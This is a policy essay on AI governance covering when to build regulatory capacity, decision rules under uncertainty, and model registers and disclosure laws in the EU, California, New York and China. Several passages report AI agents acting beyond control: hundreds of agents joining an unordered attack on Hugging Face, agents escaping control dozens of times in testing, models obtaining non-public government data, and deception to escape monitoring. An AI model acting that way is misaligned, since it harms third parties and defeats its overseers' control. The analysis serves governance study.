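### Four tasks

A task can safely wait if AI will be able to do it before the problem becomes serious, if nobody will lose an important chance to act in the meantime, and if waiting won't make AI's help arrive later, be less useful or be harder to get. This test gives different results when applied to four tasks.

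| Task | Worth doing now | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring technical staff for a regulator | Recruiting people who can judge AI systems and their advice | Filling posts for work that AI may soon do |
| Writing detailed safety standards | Rules for dangers that already exist | Most technical detail |
| Agreeing how to divide gains | A binding commitment to share | The method of payment |
| Setting rules for resources in space | Temporary limits on claims | Permanent allocation |

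**Hiring** is the problem with the strongest case for starting early. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical job listings from the US federal government since 2016 explicitly mention AI. Security clearances slow recruitment, and private companies pay more. A government that waits for better AI before hiring may have nobody who can tell whether the AI's advice is sound. Agencies also need staff who can check suppliers' work, because contractors are already involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses whose origin is known. Future systems may take over some of these jobs, which is a reason to hire people with good general judgement rather than experts in one current tool.

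**Detailed safety standards** can mostly wait. AI is comparatively good at drafting, and a threshold written for today's models may be obsolete within months. The exceptions are standards for dangers that already exist, such as the flaw SecureBio found in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, because those standards would be useful before superintelligence arrives. Regulators can also collect test results and accident reports now for a later system to learn from.

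**An agreement to share the gains** needs an early commitment, because the likely winners will lose interest in sharing. This may already be happening in the United States, since OpenAI's shareholders can tell from its valuation roughly how much they would be giving up. The bargain also does little for countries with no realistic chance of building superintelligence, because they have no potential winnings to trade. They would have to rely on generosity or some other source of bargaining power. Economists and officials can work out the payment details later.

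**Space rules** are urgent for a different reason. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Early rules on asteroid mining could set a precedent for much larger claims. Diplomats could agree now on limits that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, and leave for later the question of who should own distant stars. The critic in the forum discussion objects to such triggers in AI policy because it may be too late to act by the time anyone confirms that the condition has been met. The objection is weaker for space, because other countries can see a mining industry growing, whereas an AI model could escape from a laboratory unnoticed.

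### Could AI make institutions fast enough?

The case for acting early depends on the assumption that institutions will stay slow. If governments use AI too, they may be able to wait and still act in time.

Some early results are encouraging. British officials used the tool Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses on water reform. According to government figures cited by Stokel-Walker, the sorting took around two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking it. In Kazakhstan, a model built on a database of more than 800,000 legal acts helped draft a bill on children's online safety with over 120 amendments. Deputies revised the proposals and sent the bill to the government for review, according to Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill*. Alberta tried AI drafting on a law about whisky. Mondaq's *Distilled Law, Part 2* reports that the responsible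 minister considered it a suitable test because no lives were at stake.

The US Department of Transportation has a more ambitious plan. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department wanted to use Google's Gemini to take rules from idea to complete draft in 30 days. Its general counsel said a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that "good enough" would do. In a demonstration, Gemini produced something resembling a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation.

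Faster drafting may not make the whole process much faster. Suppose a rule takes 30 months, including six months of drafting. Even if AI made drafting instantaneous, the rule would still take 24 months. To finish ten times as fast, the government would have to cut those 24 months to three, and they include time for the public to object and for officials to change their minds. AI can help with some of that work, as Consult did, but it can't make legislators agree.

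It is also unclear how well current models handle unprecedented problems. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) rates drafting as perhaps their greatest strength in policymaking at present. But *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), in which AI agents drafted basic rules for themselves, found a limit to their creativity. More capable systems may overcome that limit, so the finding is more a reason for caution about today's tools than an objection to waiting for better ones.

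Governments have to prepare even to use AI well. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that agencies that adopt AI too slowly may end up rushing during a crisis, with less time for testing. She also warns that hasty adoption can be dangerous, and that AI companies could use their position as suppliers to influence policy or escape oversight. The transport plan is a concrete reason for concern, since the department regulates self-driving cars and Google's parent company owns Waymo, which operates them. Nobody has shown that Gemini favours Waymo, but the department needs staff who could notice if it did. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

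Federal agencies are already struggling to complete the required checks on their use of AI. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how agencies were managing the risks. So the hope that AI will speed up government is a reason to hire and train people early.

### Rules that bind wiser successors

Early rules could also make later decisions worse, because people who understand more about AI or ethics may be bound by a treaty written by people who understood less. Forethought, the research group behind MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, has published a piece raising a related worry that AI could lock in 21st-century moral beliefs. Its author would rather hand decisions to systems that reflect carefully and revise their judgements, even if their conclusions differ greatly from current practice.

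Precedents are valuable because they last, but if a space treaty lasts 60 years, its mistakes may last as long. This risk is a much stronger argument against detailed, permanent rules than against hiring staff or agreeing to a temporary ban. An expiry date helps, although a country that benefits from a temporary rule may fight to keep it.

Leaving space settlement without rules can also constrain later generations. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a settled star system would be comparatively easy to defend, so whoever arrived first might keep it indefinitely. A wiser generation could amend a poor treaty more easily than it could reclaim a settled star system.

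## When to build institutions under uncertainty

A poor treaty and a free-for-all can both be hard to undo. Lawmakers face the same problem with AI, and they have to choose while they still know little about what the technology will do.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The pacing problem arises because a legislature may not revisit a law for years after passing it, while developers keep improving their products. If an AI capability doubles every year and a law takes three years to pass, the systems on sale when the law takes effect will be eight times as capable as those its drafters had in mind.

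Officials also tend to underestimate this kind of growth. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off or decline. The industry actually grew by about 25% a year, enough to make it nine times as large in ten years.

A faster legislature would still have to know what laws to write. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this difficulty, known as *Collingridge's dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

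Collingridge's main example was the car, as the philosopher Marvin Croy explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed how cars worked, but nobody could have foreseen the problems of air pollution and leaded petrol. Today everyone knows about these problems, but changing the car means changing many other things that have grown up around it. AI may already pose both difficulties at once. Its largest effects are still unknown, yet investors in the frontier developers have a strong interest in keeping the business as it is.

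The dilemma describes a tendency that regulators have often overcome. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes many of their successes to the fact that the new technologies caused harm in familiar ways. A regulator can limit a known pollutant without understanding the new factory process that emits it. Regulators do worse when the cause of harm is new, when the risk depends on how people respond, or when a technology is a loosely defined capability with many uses. AI poses both kinds of risk. If a chatbot helps someone plan a chemical attack, the attacker still needs chemicals, which governments already know how to control. A newer kind of problem arose when hundreds of AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had ordered.

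Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they turn out to be wrong, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. That meant keeping several technologies available and avoiding projects with large fixed costs. He was writing mainly about choices between technologies, but a legislature can apply this advice to its own laws.

### Four answers

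**Permissionless innovation** is the libertarian writer Adam Thierer's term for letting developers try things without asking first. Government would enforce existing laws and help industry agree on voluntary standards. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson makes a similar case in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), arguing that the general law of contracts, crimes and compensation for injury already covers new technologies, and that judges can adapt it case by case. Legislators lack the detailed, constantly changing knowledge they would need to do better. Large technology companies are also likely to shape any rules meant to restrain them, and agencies can become too slowed by procedure to update those rules later.

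This answer assumes that courts can deal with most harms after they happen and that early rules would do more damage than they prevent. The first assumption fails in the worst cases, because a court cannot compensate people killed by an engineered pathogen. Winter and Bullock point out that hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market. They conclude that people who would leave AI to the market usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become that powerful.

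The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as **"normal technology"** in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal, so the label allows for very large effects. They claim that these effects arrive slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new capability changes the economy. A later guide in their newsletter of the same name rejects sudden take-off scenarios and says people will be better able to prepare for later stages when those stages are closer.

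*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) accepts that misuse of AI can happen faster than adoption by businesses, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first. It calls for governments to invest heavily now in making society more resilient, through ordinary policymaking, and warns that governments which fail to do this may be forced into measures that are "more onerous and less effective". It does not call for "extraordinary" intervention, such as limits on which models companies may release.

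In the most recent general statement of the framework, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says it holds unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through AI systems that improve their successors. OpenAI's "High" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra in that area doesn't show that one has occurred. If one did, a government might have less time to respond than it needs to set up an agency, so waiting for a discontinuity before preparing would be risky.

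**Precaution** puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the strictest version, government forbids anything that might endanger the public until someone proves it safe. Nobody could prove that of a transformative technology, so this version would ban it for the foreseeable future. The European Union uses a milder version that weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate. A third version, for catastrophes, holds that if human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. The comparison then gives no answer, because the stakes are infinite on both sides.

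Supporters of precaution can also make their case without appealing to infinite values. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. If he is right, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour even very expensive restrictions, provided they worked. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions would work, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research.

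**Radical optionality** is Winter and Bullock's own answer. Governments would avoid overregulating for now while rapidly building the capacity to regulate well later. *Option value* is what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known, and they would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within the next ten years.
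2. People are profoundly uncertain about what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, and how best to manage them.
3. A transformative technology with both civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity to provide that oversight will take years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

The first assumption is modest. In a shorter restatement in July, Bullock (2026) extended the period to about 15 years and wrote that even a small chance was enough. The third assumption has become easier to believe since April, because an administration opposed to licensing used export controls against Anthropic in June. The second assumption is a problem for planning because people who don't know what AI will do can't be sure what a regulator will need. Winter and Bullock respond by choosing measures that should be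 useful in many situations, such as hiring experts, testing models, requiring disclosure, protecting whistleblowers and guarding AI systems against theft.

The fourth assumption matters most for timing. If a government could build a competent regulator in a month, it could accept the other three and still wait. The argument also makes an unlisted fifth assumption, that the proposed measures would barely slow innovation. That assumption is plausible for hiring but less certain for audits, which Winter and Bullock consider more burdensome than disclosure.

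They argue that people who want stricter rules should support these measures too, because a treaty banning frontier development has "no realistic chance" in the near future. They published that judgement in April 2026, and by September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a global slowdown. Political forecasts can go out of date as quickly as forecasts about AI, though one executive's call is still far from a treaty.

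### A rule for deciding

These positions are easier to compare with a simple rule. A government should build an institution now if

p × r × L > c + q × H

- *p* is the chance that society will need the institution within its lead time, the time it takes to build.
- *r* is the share of the loss that the institution would avert.
- *L* is the loss society would suffer without it.
- *c* is the cost of building and running it.
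- *q* is the chance that it misfires, for example by blocking useful products.
- *H* is the harm it does if it misfires.

Needs that arise after the lead time don't count towards *p*, because a government could start later and still be ready. The table applies the rule to two measures, using invented figures.

| | Hiring staff to test models | Licensing every new model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of need within lead time (p) | 5% | 5% |
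| Share of loss averted (r) | 1% | 5% |
| Loss (L) | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
| **Expected benefit** | **$5 billion** | **$25 billion** |
| Cost (c) | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Chance of misfiring (q) | 5% | 30% |
| Harm if it misfires (H) | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| **Expected cost** | **$2 billion** | **$62 billion** |
| Value of p needed to break even | 2% | 12.4% |

Someone who puts *p* at 1% should reject both measures, which is close to Thierer's position. At 5%, the government should hire the testers but not require licences, as Winter and Bullock would recommend. At 15%, both measures are worthwhile, and the case for precaution begins to look strong. The disagreement also involves other variables. Dickinson would probably choose much higher values for *q* and *H*, and Winter and Bullock's doubt about restrictions in democracies concerns *r*.

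The time it takes to build an institution strongly affects when to start. Suppose there is a 4% chance each year that society will suddenly need licensing. If a licensing system takes five years to build, the chance that the need arises in that time is 18.5% (1 − 0.96⁵), so the government should start now. If it takes two years, the chance is only 7.8%, and the government can wait. Trained staff and clear legal powers could shorten the lead time in this way, so building that capacity has the added benefit of making it safer to delay restrictions.

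Winter and Bullock argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money for a measure is wasted, a 5% chance of "some positive impact" would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation". For a $1 billion programme, success would have to be worth $20 trillion, twice the entire loss in the table. To break even, success would have to be worth $20 billion, or 0.2% of the loss. So the weaker claim, that a programme can be worth funding even if the money will probably be wasted, is easy to accept. The thousandfold return requires either much larger stakes or a very cheap programme.

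The phrase "some positive impact" also doesn't specify how large the impact is, and the impact of each extra dollar will shrink as spending grows. With a 5% chance of need and a $10 trillion loss, each extra billion dollars has to avert another 0.2% of the loss to be worth spending. The first billion might attract excellent staff, but there might be nobody left to hire with the hundredth.

A more serious problem is that the claim treats wasted money as the worst outcome. In the table, the testing staff produce an expected gain of $4 billion before counting any harm they might cause. A 5% chance of doing $80 billion of harm would cancel that gain. Winter and Bullock do warn governments against counterproductive measures, so their claim is strongest for spending that can do little damage and much weaker for new powers.

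Nobody can measure most of these quantities. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list a 2024 essay whose title calls estimates of existential risk from AI "too unreliable to inform policy". The rule can't make these quantities measurable, but it shows which guesses a conclusion depends on. People who reject numerical estimates still have to decide whether to build an institution, and their decision will imply some view about the risk.

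### Why irreversibility can favour either side

People often argue for early action because the spread of AI may be irreversible. But laws are hard to reverse too. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a bad federal law could last a long time.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 40% chance a new kind of AI is dangerous, and that researchers will find out within a year whether it is. A strict rule does 100 units of good if the AI is dangerous and 50 units of harm if it is safe.

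| Choice | Result if dangerous (40%) | Result if safe (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | +100 | −50 | 10 |
| Wait a year, then decide | +80 | 0 | 32 |
| Wait a year while the AI becomes entrenched | +20 | 0 | 8 |
| Rule now that ends after a year unless renewed | +100 | −5 | 37 |

Waiting is better than a permanent rule if the government can still act effectively in a year. Waiting is slightly worse if the AI is so widespread by then that a rule can do little. A temporary rule is best because it avoids both kinds of irreversibility, but only if lobbying doesn't keep it in force indefinitely.

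Croy objects that flexibility costs money and that nobody can estimate the right price early on. In this example the temporary rule is worth 5 units more than waiting, so paying 6 to make it possible would be a mistake, but a government could know that only if it already had the estimates in the table. He also denies that people can simply maximise their options, since every decision closes some and opens others, so they have to predict which ones they will want.

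This is a good objection to optionality as a complete theory. Winter and Bullock partly accept it, since they admit that their own plan depends on predicting that transformative AI may arrive and will probably have military uses. But those predictions are much less detailed than the ones needed to write a safety standard, and Croy himself thinks limited predictions can justify some flexibility.

### How earlier decisions turned out

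Winter and Bullock write that overregulation of nuclear energy arguably deprived society of cheap, clean electricity, and that the extra air pollution has probably caused hundreds of thousands of premature deaths. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the same industry as a safety success. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island exposed the public to so little radiation that projected deaths are zero. Projected radiation deaths from the 2011 Fukushima accident also round to zero, although the evacuation killed about 50 vulnerable people. Chernobyl caused roughly 35 early deaths and is projected to cause about 4,000 more from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

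Both accounts could be right. Strict rules may have made reactors safe but so expensive that utilities burned coal instead. In terms of the decision rule, the share of harm averted was high, but so was the harm from misfiring. Winter and Bullock write "arguably", which leaves open how much of nuclear power's cost came from regulation. Nuclear safety also had the advantage that a small number of expert organisations run the reactors. AI shares this advantage only in part, because a few companies train frontier models but millions of people use them.

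In 1992 the US Congress tried to regulate home taping early with the Audio Home Recording Act. According to Winter and Bullock, the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They contrast the law with the government's hands-off approach to the early internet, which they think looks better in hindsight.

The Audio Home Recording Act is good evidence that early rules can achieve little, but weaker evidence that they do great harm, since a law that no longer matters can't block much. The internet shows that waiting can work for a technology whose early failures were survivable. But two examples can't show how early rules usually perform. Winter and Bullock mention a third case, the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer and reversed the damage. Governments acted after the harm had begun, which worked because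 the ozone layer could recover. The same delay would be disastrous if the harm couldn't be undone.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in the summer of 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model built on a model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that the bill's threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, and that changing it would have required a new bill.

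"Obsolete" is too strong if the aim was to cover the most expensive models, since the bill would still have applied to any that passed the threshold. The $6 million also covers only one training run, not the research that led to it. But if the aim was to cover the most dangerous models, cost had become a poor way to identify them. Earlier versions of the bill left the definition to a regulator, who could have updated it. Legislators probably added the fixed threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them. Greater flexibility would therefore have had drawbacks, as Croy argues, including more uncertainty for small companies.

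**The attempted ban on state AI laws.** In June 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. Lawyers call this kind of federal override *pre-emption*. The final version would have lasted five years, exempted some laws and applied only to states that accepted certain federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Supporters of the ban on state AI rules feared that AI companies would have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Winter and Bullock accept that a single federal framework would be better, but object to removing state rules before one exists. Congress passes so few laws that it might neither replace the state rules nor lift the ban. Winter and Bullock say the federal government had never overridden state laws on an emerging technology before deciding how to regulate it. They recommend replacing state rules one subject at a time.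 For example, Congress would override state disclosure laws in the same bill that created a federal disclosure law.

Their argument is convincing when applied to a broad ban, although they go too far in calling the burden of differing state laws "almost purely hypothetical". Some of the many AI bills before state legislatures at the time could have been costly, but most bills never become law. California and New York have since enacted laws requiring frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Both laws mostly require documents like those the companies were already producing voluntarily. So far, leaving states free to regulate has produced fairly light rules for frontier developers, though heavier ones could follow.

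### Would governments misuse the options?

One objection to radical optionality is that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should oversee the agencies, and that most of their proposals create little power to abuse. The second point is persuasive for hiring and testing, but less so for their proposal that regulators should define which models a law covers, because a new definition can suddenly subject a company to many obligations. Bullock admitted in July that he couldn't promise nobody would abuse new powers.

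The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic offers evidence both for and against building institutions early. Its improvised use of export controls fits Winter and Bullock's warning that unprepared governments regulate badly. But the department answered to an elected president, and oversight by elected politicians doesn't guarantee restraint when they want the power used.

A second objection is that agencies may lose democratic legitimacy if they gain speed by skipping public consultation or taking over decisions from legislators. The US Supreme Court has also recently limited how much power Congress can hand to agencies. Winter and Bullock call for a balance, and argue that an unprepared government is more likely to panic and take over AI development in a secret crash programme. Such a takeover would be worse for democracy than a regulator with flexible rules, but few critics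 are proposing one. They want to know who decides when restraint should end. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, but they don't say what the event should be or who should confirm it. A legislature could settle both in advance and require its own vote to keep the rules in force. This would be slower, but it would leave the main decision with elected representatives.

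The most serious objection is that a government might use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its opponents. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Such systems would offer little protection if the government changed the law first.

They illustrate the danger with a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. In the interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, the former White House adviser tells Mounk that Anthropic's contract restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to give up those restrictions, the department cancelled the contract and also declared Claude a supply-chain risk, which barred the department's other contractors from using Claude in some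 or all of their work. Governments usually reserve that label for companies under the influence of a foreign rival.

Winter and Bullock point out that in a real emergency, a government might need to remove an AI system from its supply chain just as quickly. That makes it hard to write an emergency power that can't also be used for retaliation. Their best defence is that some kinds of capacity help a government protect people much more than they help it threaten them. Testing models for dangerous abilities is probably one of these, although the same tests could help a government choose the best system for surveillance. The department punished Anthropic with powers it already had, and not hiring model testers would have left those powers in place.

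## Registers and disclosure: how governments learn what is being built

A government that tests AI models also has to find out which models exist, and no US federal law requires developers to tell the government. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers report training runs above a certain size and the results of some safety tests, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Hadfield wants legislators to create a permanent register.

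### Rules and the machinery behind them

A substantive rule, such as a ban on selling AI models that help people make nerve gas, sets out what people may do. Applying that ban requires legal infrastructure to find out which models are on sale, test them, hear the developers' objections and punish violations. In *AI safety and governance*, Hadfield contrasts her interest in this infrastructure with the more common effort to write specific standards for AI behaviour, such as those in the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

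Her case for a register starts from the claim that a state can't regulate what it can't see. She borrows the term *legibility* from the scholar James Scott, who used it for a state's ability to identify the people and property under its authority. Early states mapped plots of land to tax the owners. The Qin dynasty began imposing surnames on China's population in the fourth century BCE. Modern governments register doctors, companies, cars, pesticides and medical devices.

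The claim is too strong, because courts punish fraud without keeping a register of fraudsters. But courts usually act after a victim complains, so a register is most useful for harms that no court could put right.

Hadfield describes how medieval guilds kept registers of their members, and how rulers used the system to restrict entry to a trade and share out the profits. A register of AI developers could protect established companies in the same way if registering became expensive.

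### A register of frontier models

Hadfield first made the proposal with the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, 2023). She later helped McKernon, Glasser and colleagues write a longer version, *AI Model Registries*. The registry would work in five steps.

A developer would have to register its most advanced models before offering them in the country. In 2023 Hadfield and her co-authors suggested setting the threshold just above GPT-4, the largest model then available, because governments lacked knowledge of models beyond that size. They did not claim that models became dangerous at that point, and they expected officials to adjust the threshold.

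**Disclosure.** The developer would report how much computing power and data it used, where the data came from, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model has. It would also describe its safety tests and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. It could choose which tests to run but could face penalties for fraud or omissions.

Only the government would see the filing. Hadfield wants to inform the state and would leave public transparency to separate laws. Confidentiality would also give developers less reason to write vaguely, since their competitors wouldn't read the filing. The drawback is that outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were ignoring a warning.

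Secrets could still leak from the register. It wouldn't contain the models themselves, but a thief could learn which ones have dangerous abilities. Government computers aren't always secure against AI, either. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

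A registration law could require businesses that buy access to a model to confirm that it is registered, and penalize those that don't, much as employers must already check that a new worker may legally work in the country. The government then wouldn't have to find every unregistered seller, and foreign developers would have to register if they wanted business customers.

**Suspension.** Suppose one developer reports that its new model can design a pathogen. Officials could ask other developers, who may never have tested for this, whether their models can do the same, and suspend the registration of any that posed the same danger. Each customer's software would check the register, perhaps every time it sent the model a request, and stop using a suspended model, so commercial sales could end within hours.

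Registration requires no safety standard, but suspension does, because officials have to decide how much danger justifies it. Legislators would need to settle who makes that decision, how a developer can appeal, and what happens to customers, such as hospitals, that depend on the model. A register could replace June's improvised export controls with a proper procedure, but it would also give a vindictive government a quicker way to punish a company.

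The buyers' check doesn't work for every model. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it without contacting the developer again, so suspending its registration wouldn't disable existing copies. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released in 2024, which is more than outside estimates for GPT-4. This casts doubt on Hadfield's claim that open-weight models are considerably smaller than GPT-4 and therefore fall outside the frontier. The check also misses a developer that uses its own model internally, because there is no buyer.

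### Whom to sue when an AI agent breaks a contract

Hadfield proposes a second register for AI agents that do business on their own. Suppose an agent sets up an online shop and orders 5,000 lamps from a small manufacturer for $60,000. It has the lamps delivered to a rented warehouse, resells them, and never pays the manufacturer.

Without a register, the manufacturer has a contract but may not know whose agent signed it. To sue, it generally needs a defendant's name and an address for the court papers. It could ask a court to order the web host, the payment company and the model's developer to hand over their records. In California it could begin the case against unnamed "Does", as the state did with 100 defendants in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The manufacturer would still have to identify whoever it was suing eventually, and the search could cost more than the lamps.

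With a register, the manufacturer would ask for the agent's registration number before shipping anything. What happens next depends on a choice that legislators would have to make:

- If the law holds the user responsible for the agent's contracts, the register gives the user's name and address, and the manufacturer sues the user.
- If the law holds the developer responsible, the register identifies the developer instead.
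- If the law treats the agent as a legal person, as it treats a corporation, the manufacturer sues the agent and collects from the agent's own assets. Hadfield notes that such an agent would need money or insurance to pay claims.

A dishonest user could still register an agent under a company with no money, or have it pose as a human customer. So the register would help most in ordinary disputes between businesses that want to keep trading. It would do little about an attack like the one on Hugging Face, since an agent breaking into a server has no reason to show its registration number. Private registers could handle some disputes, but Hadfield points out that they can manage relations only among their own members and the parties to a transaction.

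### Laws already passed

The European Union's AI Act goes further than Hadfield's register because it adds duties to reduce risk. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and publish a summary of their training data. If a model's training passes 10²⁵ calculations, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act partly exempts open-weight models unless they pose systemic risk.

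Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models itself, order developers to withdraw them from the market, and impose fines. A company with worldwide sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance, so it is too early to judge the system by its results.

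California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law sets no particular standard for these explanations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state exempts these summaries from public-records requests. This resembles Hadfield's confidential filing, except that the developer summarises its own assessment and doesn't have to list every model it is building.

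New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but adds a duty to register, so Hadfield's statement that the United States has no AI registration regime is out of date. The statutory text, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

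Despite this wording, New York will mainly register companies, while Hadfield would register models. The statement must give the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years or when something important changes. The Act doesn't list computing power or test results among the required contents, although the state can ask for more information. The registration section also doesn't require customers to check the register. A developer that ignores the duty faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough for the duty to apply. Other penalties may be larger. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would enforce registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

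**China.** China's filing system is older than the others. Since 2022 companies have had to file details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion, and rules issued in 2023 extended this requirement to public generative AI services. Providers must also submit a security assessment to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Hadfield cites a 2024 draft standard under which a model would have to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard bank "correctly". The system therefore works partly as a licence, and its tests cover political content as well as safety.

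The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the filing process by the end of 2024. This is evidence that a government can register AI services in large numbers. It is weaker evidence that filing uncovers catastrophic risks, and the 2023 rules don't cover models that companies keep in-house.

| | What developers disclose | To whom | Main penalties |
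|---|---|---|---|
| **Hadfield's register** | Model size, data, tests, known abilities and risks | Government only | Penalties for false or incomplete filings; suspension |
| **EU AI Act** | Technical documents, very large models, serious incidents; summary of training data | The Commission; the summary is public | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **California's SB 53** | Safety plans and model reports; incidents and internal-use risks | The public for the first two; the Office of Emergency Services for the others | Up to $1 million per violation |
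| **New York's RAISE Act** | Much the same as California, plus ownership and contacts | The public and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
| **China's filing rules** | Details of the algorithm and a security assessment | The Cyberspace Administration, which publishes some details | Suspension of the service; fines of up to 100,000 yuan under the algorithm rules |

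California and New York define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Llama 3.1 falls between the two, so it would count under the EU's threshold but not the American ones. Like the cost threshold in SB 1047, these thresholds could soon become a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

A developer can get around a threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model to copy a larger one. An earlier version of the New York law covered some distilled models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. In the final version, the definition depends on computing power.

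The heaviest American duties also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded start-up with no sales would escape them, even if its model were the most capable in the world. California's Department of Technology can suggest better definitions, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new Act, which should make the threshold easier to keep up to date.

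### What California learned from the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

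Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July, but there were no reports of deaths or injuries. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

An incident-reporting law gives regulators little early warning if it applies only after someone is hurt. OpenAI later asked California to extend its law to serious incidents that occur while models are still in training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. New York will require reports within 72 hours, but it uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the shorter deadline alone won't lead to more reports of near misses.

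On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under public nuisance and unfair competition laws. According to the complaint, the company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts incidents the company reported, not confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the full extent because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the office and shared information.

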